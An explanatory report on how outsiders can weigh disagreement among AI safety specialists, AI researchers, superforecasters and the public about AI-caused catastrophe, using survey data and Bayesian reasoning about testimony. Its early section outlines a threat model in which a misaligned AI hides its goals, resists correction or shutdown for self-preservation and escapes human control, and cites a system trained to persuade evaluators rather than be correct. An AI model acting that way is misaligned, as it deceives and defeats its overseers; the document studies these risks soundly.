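# Expert disagreement about AI alignment: how to weigh specialist pessimism against generalist optimism

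## The question an outsider faces

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. People who work on it tend to assign higher probabilities to an AI-caused catastrophe than experienced forecasters and many other AI researchers do. This disagreement matters for policy and for personal choices such as careers, but most people who must take a view on it cannot check the technical arguments themselves.

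One of them described the difficulty in 2022 on LessWrong, an internet forum whose members discuss reasoning and AI risk. That April Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on alignment, had posted an extremely pessimistic assessment of humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI, and within the same two weeks several laboratories published impressive new results. Another member responded with *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, a short post of advice. Its first item was to form your own expectations before reacting to anybody else's, and a footnote added that no broad consensus existed on how probable doom was. (The same member still stood by the advice three years later, in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*.)

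A self-described layperson answered that this was the part they could not do. They had read the forum's introductory essays, watched explanatory videos, and could passably explain one or two open technical problems. This seemed to help little, because to judge who was right they had to know which experts were reliable on technical points. Many people on the forum seemed to be telling them that they were going to die and should borrow money for a machine learning degree, and the layperson wrote, "I don't have the tools to evaluate whether they're right."

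A second reader agreed. They too saw good arguments for alarm, had no decisive counter-argument, and knew of clever people on both sides. That might normally be enough to act on, but the reader suspected that reading the right blogs could put them in the same position on climate change, hyperinflation or animal suffering, so they learned little from being in it. Someone else in the discussion recommended ignoring opinions and looking for hard data. Another participant replied, fairly, that data are of limited use without a framework for interpreting them, which leaves the layperson little closer to an answer.

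### What might go wrong, and why history does not settle it

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They adjust the strengths of connections in a large network until its outputs score well on some measure, and they cannot fully predict what behaviour will result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments launched at a summit in 2023, describes two ways training can go wrong. First, the measure may be an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wanted. In one experiment, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was correct, without making it correct more often. Second, the system may draw the wrong general lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place in a game.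 When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

An agent that walks to the wrong corner of a game harms nobody, and the argument for catastrophe needs several further steps. A system will usually achieve its goal better, whatever the goal is, if it stays switched on and keeps its options open, so very different goals may lead to similar intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. Alignment researchers call this instrumental convergence. A capable enough system whose goals conflicted with its developers' intentions would then have reason to conceal the conflict and resist correction. If such a system had access to money, computers or infrastructure, people might be unable to regain control of it. Some researchers think this could end in an existential catastrophe, here meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse or loss of control of comparable gravity. Others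 reject one step or another. Bengio and colleagues report that some sceptics argue that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, and others that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

An outsider can estimate most risks from how often they have happened, as actuaries do when they price fire insurance without a theory of combustion. No existential catastrophe has happened yet, but that is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. One reader of *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* noted that any observer, at any time, must find that all previous prophets of existential doom were wrong, since nobody would be around to record the exception. This holds strictly only for extinction, because a permanent loss of control could leave plenty of witnesses, and failed prophecies still show how readily people produce them. Even so, an outsider can't treat "they have always been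 wrong" as a safety record.

It is also not obvious which past cases resemble AI, and most of the dispute is about that choice. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe.) People in one cluster regard AI as a controllable tool, comparable to other software, while people in the other regard future systems as uncontrollable agents, more comparable to a species. The first group can cite a long history of software faults that engineers found and fixed, and the second can cite what has tended to happen to other species when a more capable one arrived.

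Direct evidence has grown but has not settled the question. Bengio and colleagues reviewed work published before December 2025 and concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, at levels too low to cause a loss of control. By July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, described behaviour that undermines control as a major practical challenge for safety testing and an early warning of loss-of-control scenarios. That shift should make people somewhat more concerned. How much more depends on whether such behaviour gets worse or easier to correct as systems become more capable, which the outsider again has to ask experts.

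### Which experts?

Four groups have estimated the risk of catastrophe from AI. Specialists, as this report uses the term, are researchers whose main work is AI alignment or AI safety. Other AI researchers build or study AI systems without specialising in what might go catastrophically wrong. Superforecasters are people selected for their record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and most have no special knowledge of AI. The fourth group is the public, whose views are recorded in polls. Very roughly, specialists give the highest probabilities and superforecasters the lowest, but the figures depend heavily on who asked and exactly what they asked about.

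Both groups are experts, in most ordinary senses of the word, so an outsider cannot settle the disagreement by siding with the experts. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, who puts it at effectively zero.

The survey answers are also less polarised than the two clusters might suggest. More than three quarters of Field's respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two figures add up to about 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. That position is coherent, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, but sorting people into believers and deniers would obscure it.

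On a scale from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement, the safety specialists in the sample averaged 1.57 on the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. These averages are weak evidence. About one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and safety researchers made up only 9% of the respondents, or around ten people, most of whom came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Still, the gap is wide, and it is between groups within the AI profession.

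Specialists also disagree with each other. Another participant in the 2022 discussion considered Yudkowsky a pessimistic outlier even among people who work on AI safety, and saw little reason to give his view more weight than those of other well-known alignment researchers. Some people could be counted either as specialists or as other AI researchers. Yoshua Bengio made his reputation with work on neural networks and now spends much of his time on AI safety. Counting him as a specialist makes the specialists look more distinguished, and makes the remaining "other AI researchers" look less worried than the field he came from. Reclassifying people can therefore shift the group averages without anybody changing their mind.

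### Testimony as evidence

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Deference is adopting another person's credence without judging their reasons. An inside view is a judgement based on reasoning about the details and mechanisms of the case, such as how training works or whether a system would resist being switched off. An outside view is based on facts external to the case, such as the record of similar cases or what qualified people believe. The *Quick Guide* advised building an inside view. The layperson complained that they could not build one they had any reason to trust, and had to fall back on an outside view, where the qualified people disagreed.

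Deferring is the simplest response, but it works only when there is one credence to adopt. When groups disagree, it helps to treat each group's opinion as evidence, which may be strong, weak or worthless, and to ask how far it should move someone who started with a different view.

For this, odds are handier than probabilities. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so a credence of 20% is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Write C for the claim that an AI-caused existential catastrophe will happen and T for the testimony. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences, gives

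P(C | T) / P(not C | T) = P(C) / P(not C) × P(T | C) / P(T | not C)

where P(C | T) is the probability of C given T. In words, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose that somebody begins with a credence of 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19, and then learns that specialists as a group are seriously worried. Suppose also that specialists would be this worried with probability 90% if a catastrophe were coming, and with probability 30% if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 3. The new odds are 3 to 19, and the new credence is 3/22, or about 14%. All these inputs are invented for the illustration, and the result is sensitive to them:

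| Likelihood ratio of the testimony | Starting at 1% | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (reassuring) | 0.3% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 1 (uninformative) | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 14% | 43% |
| 10 | 9% | 34% | 71% |

To understand the middle row, suppose that only people who already feared a catastrophe became specialists. Specialists would then be worried whether or not the fear was justified, so the two probabilities in the ratio would be equal. Their worry would give nobody a reason to change their mind, however intelligent and sincere they were. The same problem applies to the second reader's unease in 2022. If well-written arguments feel convincing almost as often when their conclusions are false as when they are true, then finding one convincing has a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

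Asking how probable specialists' testimony would be "if a catastrophe were coming" is slightly odd, since no specialist has seen the future. But they may be able to see present facts on which the future depends, such as how hard it is to give a system the goals its developers intended. The likelihood ratio is large to the extent that specialists' opinions follow such facts and the facts decide the outcome. The ratio also has a ceiling, because even faultless specialists might correctly conclude that the chance of catastrophe is one in five, and their testimony would then support a probability of one in five and no more.

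The same arithmetic applies to outright deference. A person at 5% who adopts a specialist's 20% has multiplied their odds by 4.75, in effect giving the testimony a likelihood ratio of 4.75. That may well be reasonable. Adopting Yampolskiy's 99% from the same starting point requires a ratio of 1,881. One can still defer to him, but that means making a much stronger claim about the reliability of one man's judgement.

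The ratios for different groups' testimony can't always be multiplied. Suppose a second group is also worried, and its opinion alone would have a ratio of 3. If the groups reached their views independently, meaning that one group's opinion gives no further information about the other's once you know whether C is true, the odds rise from 1:19 to 9:19 and the credence to 32%. If the second group took its view from the first, its agreement was expected whether or not C is true, so its ratio given the first group's opinion is close to 1 and the credence stays near 14%. The starting figure may also already include some testimony. Someone who arrived at 5% partly because they had heard that experts were worried should not then give that testimony full weight again.

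So the layperson's question divides into two easier ones about each of the four groups. How large is the likelihood ratio of the group's testimony? How much does that testimony add to the evidence already counted?

To answer these questions, the reader first needs to see what each group has said and decide whose expertise fits the question. The reader then needs to correct for how people came to join each group and for the sources they share, and look at their track records. The next step is to examine the points the disagreement depends on and decide how far to trust one's own judgement of them. The last is to combine the estimates and test the result against a decision.

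## What specialists, other AI researchers, forecasters and the public estimate

The closest thing to a common questionnaire for these groups is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute. The Institute put LEAP's ninth set of questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026, and reported the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

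The 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. Some may work on alignment, but more than half were economists or think-tank staff, so the panel's medians can't be taken as the view of alignment specialists.

### The 2026 panel

The most serious question in the ninth wave was about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. Today that would mean more than 800 million deaths. The Institute asked for separate answers under different assumptions about AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe at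 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid.

The Institute describes this as a fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Two people could therefore agree on all these conditional figures and still differ by a factor of five in their estimates of the overall danger, because one expects rapid progress and the other does not.

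The overall probability is the average of the estimates for each scenario, weighted by how likely each scenario is. If these were the only two possible scenarios, someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance would arrive at 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2%, or about 3.8% by 2100, and someone who gives it a 50% chance would arrive at 6%.

The 23% is the panel's forecast of the share of LEAP panellists who would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. In the panel's first report and the post that announced it, *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute wrongly presented this figure as the probability that experts gave to the scenario. A panellist who is certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" and one who sees a 23% chance of a unanimous vote for it would give the same forecast, but the first thinks a majority for "rapid" is practically impossible. The Institute corrected the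 wording in both places after criticism, notably from a forum user called titotal.

The ninth wave also covered a much smaller disaster: an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters, who have a reputation for optimism about AI, were the most pessimistic of the three groups on this question. In their written reasons, forecasters disagreed about whether harm would ever reach the scale of 10% of humanity. Some expected earlier, smaller disasters to provoke protective laws first. Someone who reasons this way can, without contradiction, expect an AI disaster and still think an AI catastrophe unlikely.

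### AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. In December 2024 it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six conferences and journals in 2023, and it published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, 2,052 people replied, about 10%, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The survey's most quoted question is about the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, gives the same figures, rounded.

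In the 2023 round, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The median has since doubled to 10%, while the mean has risen by about two percentage points. The doubling probably exaggerates the change in opinion, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their answer. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median would have fallen below 10% if two more people in every hundred had answered 5%.

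The spread of answers matters more to an outsider than the middle of it. While 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 25%, nearly half gave less than 10%. Other AI researchers therefore disagree among themselves, and can't be treated as a group of optimists opposed to worried specialists. They also disagree about policy. When asked about the pace of global AI development, 34% would feel most optimistic about the next five years if it went faster, 34% if it went slower, and 29% if it stayed the same. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

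Researchers give catastrophe a sizeable probability but tend to worry more about other risks. About 83% considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers who could name any concern, and only 3% put existential risk first. These results are compatible with the 10% median, because a person can think there is a one-in-ten chance of eventual disaster and still worry more about current problems such as deepfakes.

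A newer poll suggests the same mixture of views, though it is weak evidence. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in early October 2026. As Playtech reported in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. But 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good, so some of those who found the risk plausible must also have expected a good long-term effect.

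### Specialists

Data on specialists' estimates are surprisingly poor, given how much of the debate is about them. The best-known survey is from 2021, before AI became a household topic. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Rob Bensinger reported answers from 44 people who worked on long-term AI risk, out of about 117 he had asked. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The first question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and the median answer was 20%. The second asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems failed to do what the people deploying them intended, and the median was 30%.

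Neither question mentions extinction. A future in which billions of people live well could count if humanity had thrown away something far better. One commenter on the results pointed out that people who think small differences in initial conditions have huge effects later might therefore give high estimates. The same commenter noted that three earlier anonymous surveys with somewhat similar questions had all produced notably lower averages. It is hard to say how much of the difference came from the respondents and how much from the questions.

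Recent estimates come only from individuals. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, supported him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates that followed. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. SMARTmania reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10% and called his own number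 absurdly high.

Others expressed alarm without giving a percentage. Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a long-standing alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, told Scripps News that everyone dying was the most likely outcome, which implies a high probability but not a specific one.

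Some of the people in that month's news were not specialists. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so this report's definition puts him with the other AI researchers. It also puts Geoffrey Hinton there, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Asked about a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, Hinton told the BBC that this did not seem unreasonable, but he added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," which should temper his first remark. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, in International Business Times, quotes both remarks.

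These individual statements show what some well-informed people think, but they cannot show what specialists think on average. Irving and Nanda gave their figures in interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed with current and former employees of AI companies. It filmed 22 interviews and has so far published twelve. The interviewers acknowledge that they found people through their own contacts, that those who agreed mostly had something to say, and that safety teams are over-represented. Any list of named estimates is also biased because some sceptics reject the exercise and so never supply a number. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that the claim of extinction is not stated in a form anyone could prove or disprove. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, instead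 disputed one step of the extinction scenario. Making a virus requires the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and he thought an attempt would be more likely to fail than work.

### Is the public optimistic?

Polls give little support to "generalist optimism" if the term includes the public. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited by Portfolio, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% said it was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for humans to control, according to *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) on the blog SmarterArticles. *Will AI harm humans?*, published by CBS News in September 2026, reported that most Americans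 worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

The worry extends beyond the United States. In a Russian online poll of 1,800 adults in early November 2026, 59% considered fears of losing control of AI justified and 31% considered them exaggerated, Komsomolskaya Pravda reported in *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ*. Older people were more worried, with 68% of those over 60 calling the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30.

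These results are hard to reconcile with LEAP, where the median member of the public gave only 35% to an AI event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, a far smaller disaster than the end of humanity, which most people in these polls called at least somewhat likely. The samples were different, and LEAP's question had a deadline in 2050, but the answer format probably explains much of the gap. "Somewhat likely" has no fixed numerical meaning, and a respondent may choose it to express concern rather than to state a probability above one half. Numerical answers are no more reliable when the probabilities are small. In a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% under one wording and 1 in 15 million under another. Polls are therefore good evidence that the public is uneasy about AI, but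 very poor evidence of the probability it gives to extinction.

### The figures side by side

That tournament also gives the cleanest comparison between experts and superforecasters. The Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes how experts on various existential risks and superforecasters answered the same questions from June to October 2022. Not all of the tournament's AI experts were alignment specialists. The table puts their medians next to the newer figures.

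| Group | When | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% | – |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | The same, if progress is rapid | 10% | – |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, by 2050 | 62% | – |
| LEAP superforecasters | May–June 2026 | The same | 70% | – |
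| LEAP public | May–June 2026 | The same | 35% | – |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts, 1,580 analysed) | December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment, no deadline | 10% | 18.3% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts, 1,321 answers) | Autumn 2023 | The same | 5% | 16.2% |
| US adults (YouGov, 1,770) | October 2025 | AI destroys humanity, no deadline | 53% say "somewhat" or "very" likely | – |
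| AI experts, tournament | 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | – |
| Superforecasters, tournament | 2022 | The same | 2.13% | – |
| AI experts, tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | – |
| Superforecasters, tournament | 2022 | The same | 0.38% | – |
| People working on long-term AI risk (Bensinger, 44) | 2021 | Future drastically less valuable because AI does not do what its deployers intended | 30% | 40% |
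| Hubinger (individual statement) | September 2026 | Extinction within ten years | over 10% | – |
| Nanda (individual statement) | Autumn 2026 | Extinction | at least 10% | – |
| Irving (individual statement) | Autumn 2026 | Extinction, no deadline | about 50% | – |
| Williams (individual statement, as reported) | September 2026 | Extinction within three years, without regulation or slowdown | 70% | – |

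### Why the rows are hard to compare

The estimates differ most in the events they cover. In the tournament, the same AI experts gave a 12% chance of catastrophe and a 3% chance of extinction, a fourfold difference that comes from the event and not from a difference of opinion. The AI Impacts and LEAP questions overlap, but each covers outcomes the other doesn't. For example, AI systems taking permanent control of the world without killing anyone would count only for AI Impacts, while an AI-caused disaster that killed a billion people, after which civilisation recovered, would count only for LEAP.

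*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets a much lower bar for a "catastrophic" outcome, with a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion being enough. It consulted 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that, if business continues as usual, 18 of 24 types of AI risk each have a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The lower bar explains much of the large gap between these estimates and LEAP's for 2030, but the two groups still don't quite agree. LEAP's experts gave their smaller disaster a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it happens, an even chance of coming by 2035, which makes roughly 31% by 2035. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. The risks overlap heavily, so the true total would be lower, but the 272 experts do seem more worried than LEAP's.

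The period an estimate covers also matters. A constant risk of 10% per decade would total about 54% by 2100. Hubinger need not believe that, since he may think most of the danger falls within the next few years and humanity will be fairly safe if it gets through them. But his 10% is a very different opinion from a 10% that covers the whole century. Williams's 70% assumes inaction. If he thought inaction was 50% likely and put the risk at 10% otherwise, his overall estimate would be 40%.

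The wording of a question can change the answers even when the event it describes hardly changes. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would have an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and the answer was 2042. When it asked about the automation of all occupations, the answer was 2098. Since occupations consist of tasks, one would expect the two dates to be close, but they are 56 years apart, and AI Impacts says it is unclear why. The gap was 69 years in the 2023 survey. Perhaps people who are asked about occupations picture a particular job, such as nursing, and notice obstacles they would not think of when asked about "all tasks".

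Some researchers also complain, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the wording of the extinction question promotes the idea of an existential threat. The survey's leader maintains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods. She has some support from the 2024 results, in which the main version of the question produced a mean of 18.3% and the three versions together 18.2%, so the exact phrasing made little difference on average. That does not fully answer the critics, because all three versions raised the subject of extinction.

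A few high answers can pull the mean well above the median. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 10%, 20% and 60%, the median is 10%, but the 60% answer raises the mean to 18.6%. The AI Impacts results show a similar gap. A headline writer who wants researchers to sound alarmed might report the mean. Comparing one group's mean with another group's median can make them appear to disagree even when their answers are similar.

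Nine out of ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not answer. If their mean risk estimate would have been 5%, the mean for everyone contacted would be about 6%, rather than the 18% among those who replied. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts found similar response rates across most groups it could compare, which eases concern about bias by traits such as career stage or country. It could not tell whether worried researchers were more willing to answer. They may have been, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The direction of the error in the risk estimates is still unclear, because people who expect AI to become very powerful may also fear it more. AI Impacts also thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies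 are under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

Estimates can depend heavily on who responds, and the audience at a public event at Harvard University is an extreme case. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's mean estimate of extinction risk before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers asked almost the same question in 2023. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, but self-selection may not explain the whole difference, because the organisers also changed the wording slightly and offered ranges instead of a blank space.

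### The gaps that remain

None of this removes the gap between AI experts and superforecasters, at least as it stood in 2022. Both groups answered the same questions, with the same deadline, in the same months. In odds, the experts' median was about six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. (The Institute's later study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, found 20% against 0.12%, but the Institute had picked participants because they disagreed.) General optimism about technology does not explain the difference very well, because in 2026 superforecasters thought the smaller AI disaster was more likely than the experts did.

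Hubinger also disagrees with the median LEAP expert, and the differences in wording strengthen the case, because his estimate covers a narrower event with an earlier deadline. Extinction within ten years would count as a LEAP catastrophe well before 2050, so he must give such a catastrophe a probability above 10%. The median expert gives it 5% by 2050, even assuming rapid progress. Williams disagrees with the median expert in the same way if he expects neither regulation nor a slowdown. Irving's 50% can't be compared like this because it has no date.

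It is harder to establish whether specialists as a group are much more worried than other AI researchers. Bensinger's 30% and AI Impacts' 10% come from different questions asked in different years, and Field's more direct comparison rests on about ten safety researchers. Field also found that the people least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned. Together, these results make it fairly credible that specialists are more worried, but they don't give a credible estimate of how much more. The two groups' views certainly overlap, since about one in four of the AI researchers who answered in 2024 gave a probability of at least 25%, which is more than the minimum that Hubinger or Nanda named.

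## Deciding which expertise the question needs

In 2022 superforecasters and AI experts answered the same questions about catastrophe, and their odds differed by a factor of about six. A layperson needs to work out what each group is good at before deciding how much weight each answer deserves.

Philosophers have studied the general form of this problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a novice can have good reason to trust one of two experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or none they would rely on. That rules out the method scientists use on each other, which is to compare a colleague's claims with what they already know. Goldman's novice is more like a juror who hears two witnesses to a crime. The juror didn't see it happen, but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman looked for equivalents of these checks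 and listed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who can judge expertise think of them, including the degrees and other credentials they have awarded
- each expert's interests and biases
- each expert's track record

Goldman thinks that track record may be the best of his five sources of evidence about experts. *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust* (Douven and Kriegeskorte, 2026) describes a computer model in which simulated people gave more weight to whoever outperformed them, and the community learned whom to defer to. That only works if there are results to learn from. Goldman is more cautious about counting how many experts agree, because experts who merely copy one another add no evidence, though Coady (2006) disputes the principle behind this in *When experts disagree*.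 An expert's incentives are often easy to discover, but a bias shared by a whole field is much harder to see from outside. The other two sources, arguments and credentials, are usually what a layperson meets first.

### Arguments and credentials

Goldman distinguishes claims that only experts can check from claims that anyone can check. Most expert arguments depend heavily on the first kind, so following the argument is rarely enough to justify a novice in believing the conclusion.

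Laypeople may overestimate how much of the argument for pessimism about alignment they have checked, because its first step is so easy. Anyone can follow the reasoning that a system will usually achieve its goal better if it stays switched on. But whether this applies to a real system depends on whether training gives the system lasting goals, which a novice can't judge.

Goldman also describes an indirect way to use arguments. If one expert answers every objection the other raises, while the other leaves objections unanswered, that is some evidence that the first expert knows more, even if the novice doesn't know whether any of the answers are correct.

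Some sceptics object that people can always turn an AI system off. Specialists answer that a capable system would have a reason to prevent this, or to hide its aims until it could. A sceptic may reply that future systems will be tools with no aims of their own, and specialists can respond that companies already build agents that pursue goals over long tasks. As the argument continues, a layperson can at least notice if somebody stops answering and repeats the original point. Specialists do fairly well here, since repeating "just turn it off" doesn't answer their reply. They do less well against Heidy Khlaaf's complaint that nobody has stated the extinction claim in a form that could be proved or disproved. Some specialists have given dates and percentages, but nobody would survive to confirm a correct prediction of extinction, and a percentage for a single event is hard to refute.

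The two sides don't take part equally, which seriously weakens this evidence. Specialists spend their careers on these exchanges, while most other AI researchers have never written about them. A physicist who ignores letters about perpetual-motion machines hasn't lost an argument. If unworried researchers would mostly stay silent whether or not the specialists were right, their silence is very weak evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). Goldman adds that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of knowledge, because a well-coached witness can give them too. Arguments are therefore most informative where a sceptic has engaged at length, so those exchanges are the best place for a layperson to start.

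Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because an institution certifies people once they have mastered the methods it considers fundamental and know what it takes to be the basic facts. A doctorate in machine learning therefore reflects agreement among people whose methods work, as anyone can see from their systems that translate text and write programs. A place on an AI safety fellowship reflects agreement among people who mostly already think the problem is serious, so it is good evidence that the holder understands the field's ideas but much weaker evidence that the ideas are true.

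Many specialists also have ordinary credentials in machine learning, so outsiders can't dismiss them as unqualified. But those credentials don't settle the matter in the specialists' favour either. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio take the risk of extinction seriously, and LeCun does not. Their disagreement shows that neither alarm nor the lack of it comes simply from failing to understand neural networks.

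### Information and judgement

Some philosophers define an expert as a person whose credence one would adopt on learning it. Roussos (2020) points out in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema* that this definition is little help to someone trying to find an expert. Asking why a person's credence would deserve adopting is more useful. In *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, Hall (2004) distinguishes a "database-expert", who has more information than you do, from an "analyst-expert", who is better at working out what a given body of information implies. A person can be either or both.

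Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, uses the example of a weather forecaster to separate the same two qualities, information and judgement. If she has all the data but is drunk, you shouldn't trust her conclusions. If she is sober and says the chance of rain is 5%, but you have been secretly seeding the clouds, her judgement is fine but her information is incomplete, so you should ask what she would say if she knew about the seeding.

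Write H for the claim in question, P for your own probabilities, P′ for the adviser's, and X for whatever you know and the adviser doesn't. If you defer to both her information and her judgement, then

P(H | the adviser's probabilities are P′) = P′(H)

and if you defer only to her judgement, then

P(H | the adviser's probabilities are P′) = P′(H | X)

The second formula matters when an estimate is old. In 2022, the superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13%. Suppose a layperson trusts their judgement completely, but has since read about experimental results that they would have considered three times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't. The odds rise from about 0.022 to about 0.065, so the layperson's estimate should be about 6%. The factor of three is invented, and it is hard to guess how somebody else would react to evidence.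 But someone who copies the 2.13% is assuming that nothing relevant has happened since 2022.

Superforecasters are the clearest example of analysts. They earned the title by judging evidence well on many different subjects, and most have no special knowledge of AI. Their skill at questions that resolve within a few years may not carry over to a question about the end of the century.

Other AI researchers mainly have information about how developers build and train systems and which methods have disappointed. Even this information is narrower than it sounds. Field quotes Roman Yampolskiy's observation that AI researchers are typically experts in one sub-branch, such as computer vision, which doesn't make them experts on safety any more than being a software developer makes someone an expert on cybersecurity. Yampolskiy is one of the most pessimistic specialists, so he has an interest in making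 this point, but it seems correct.

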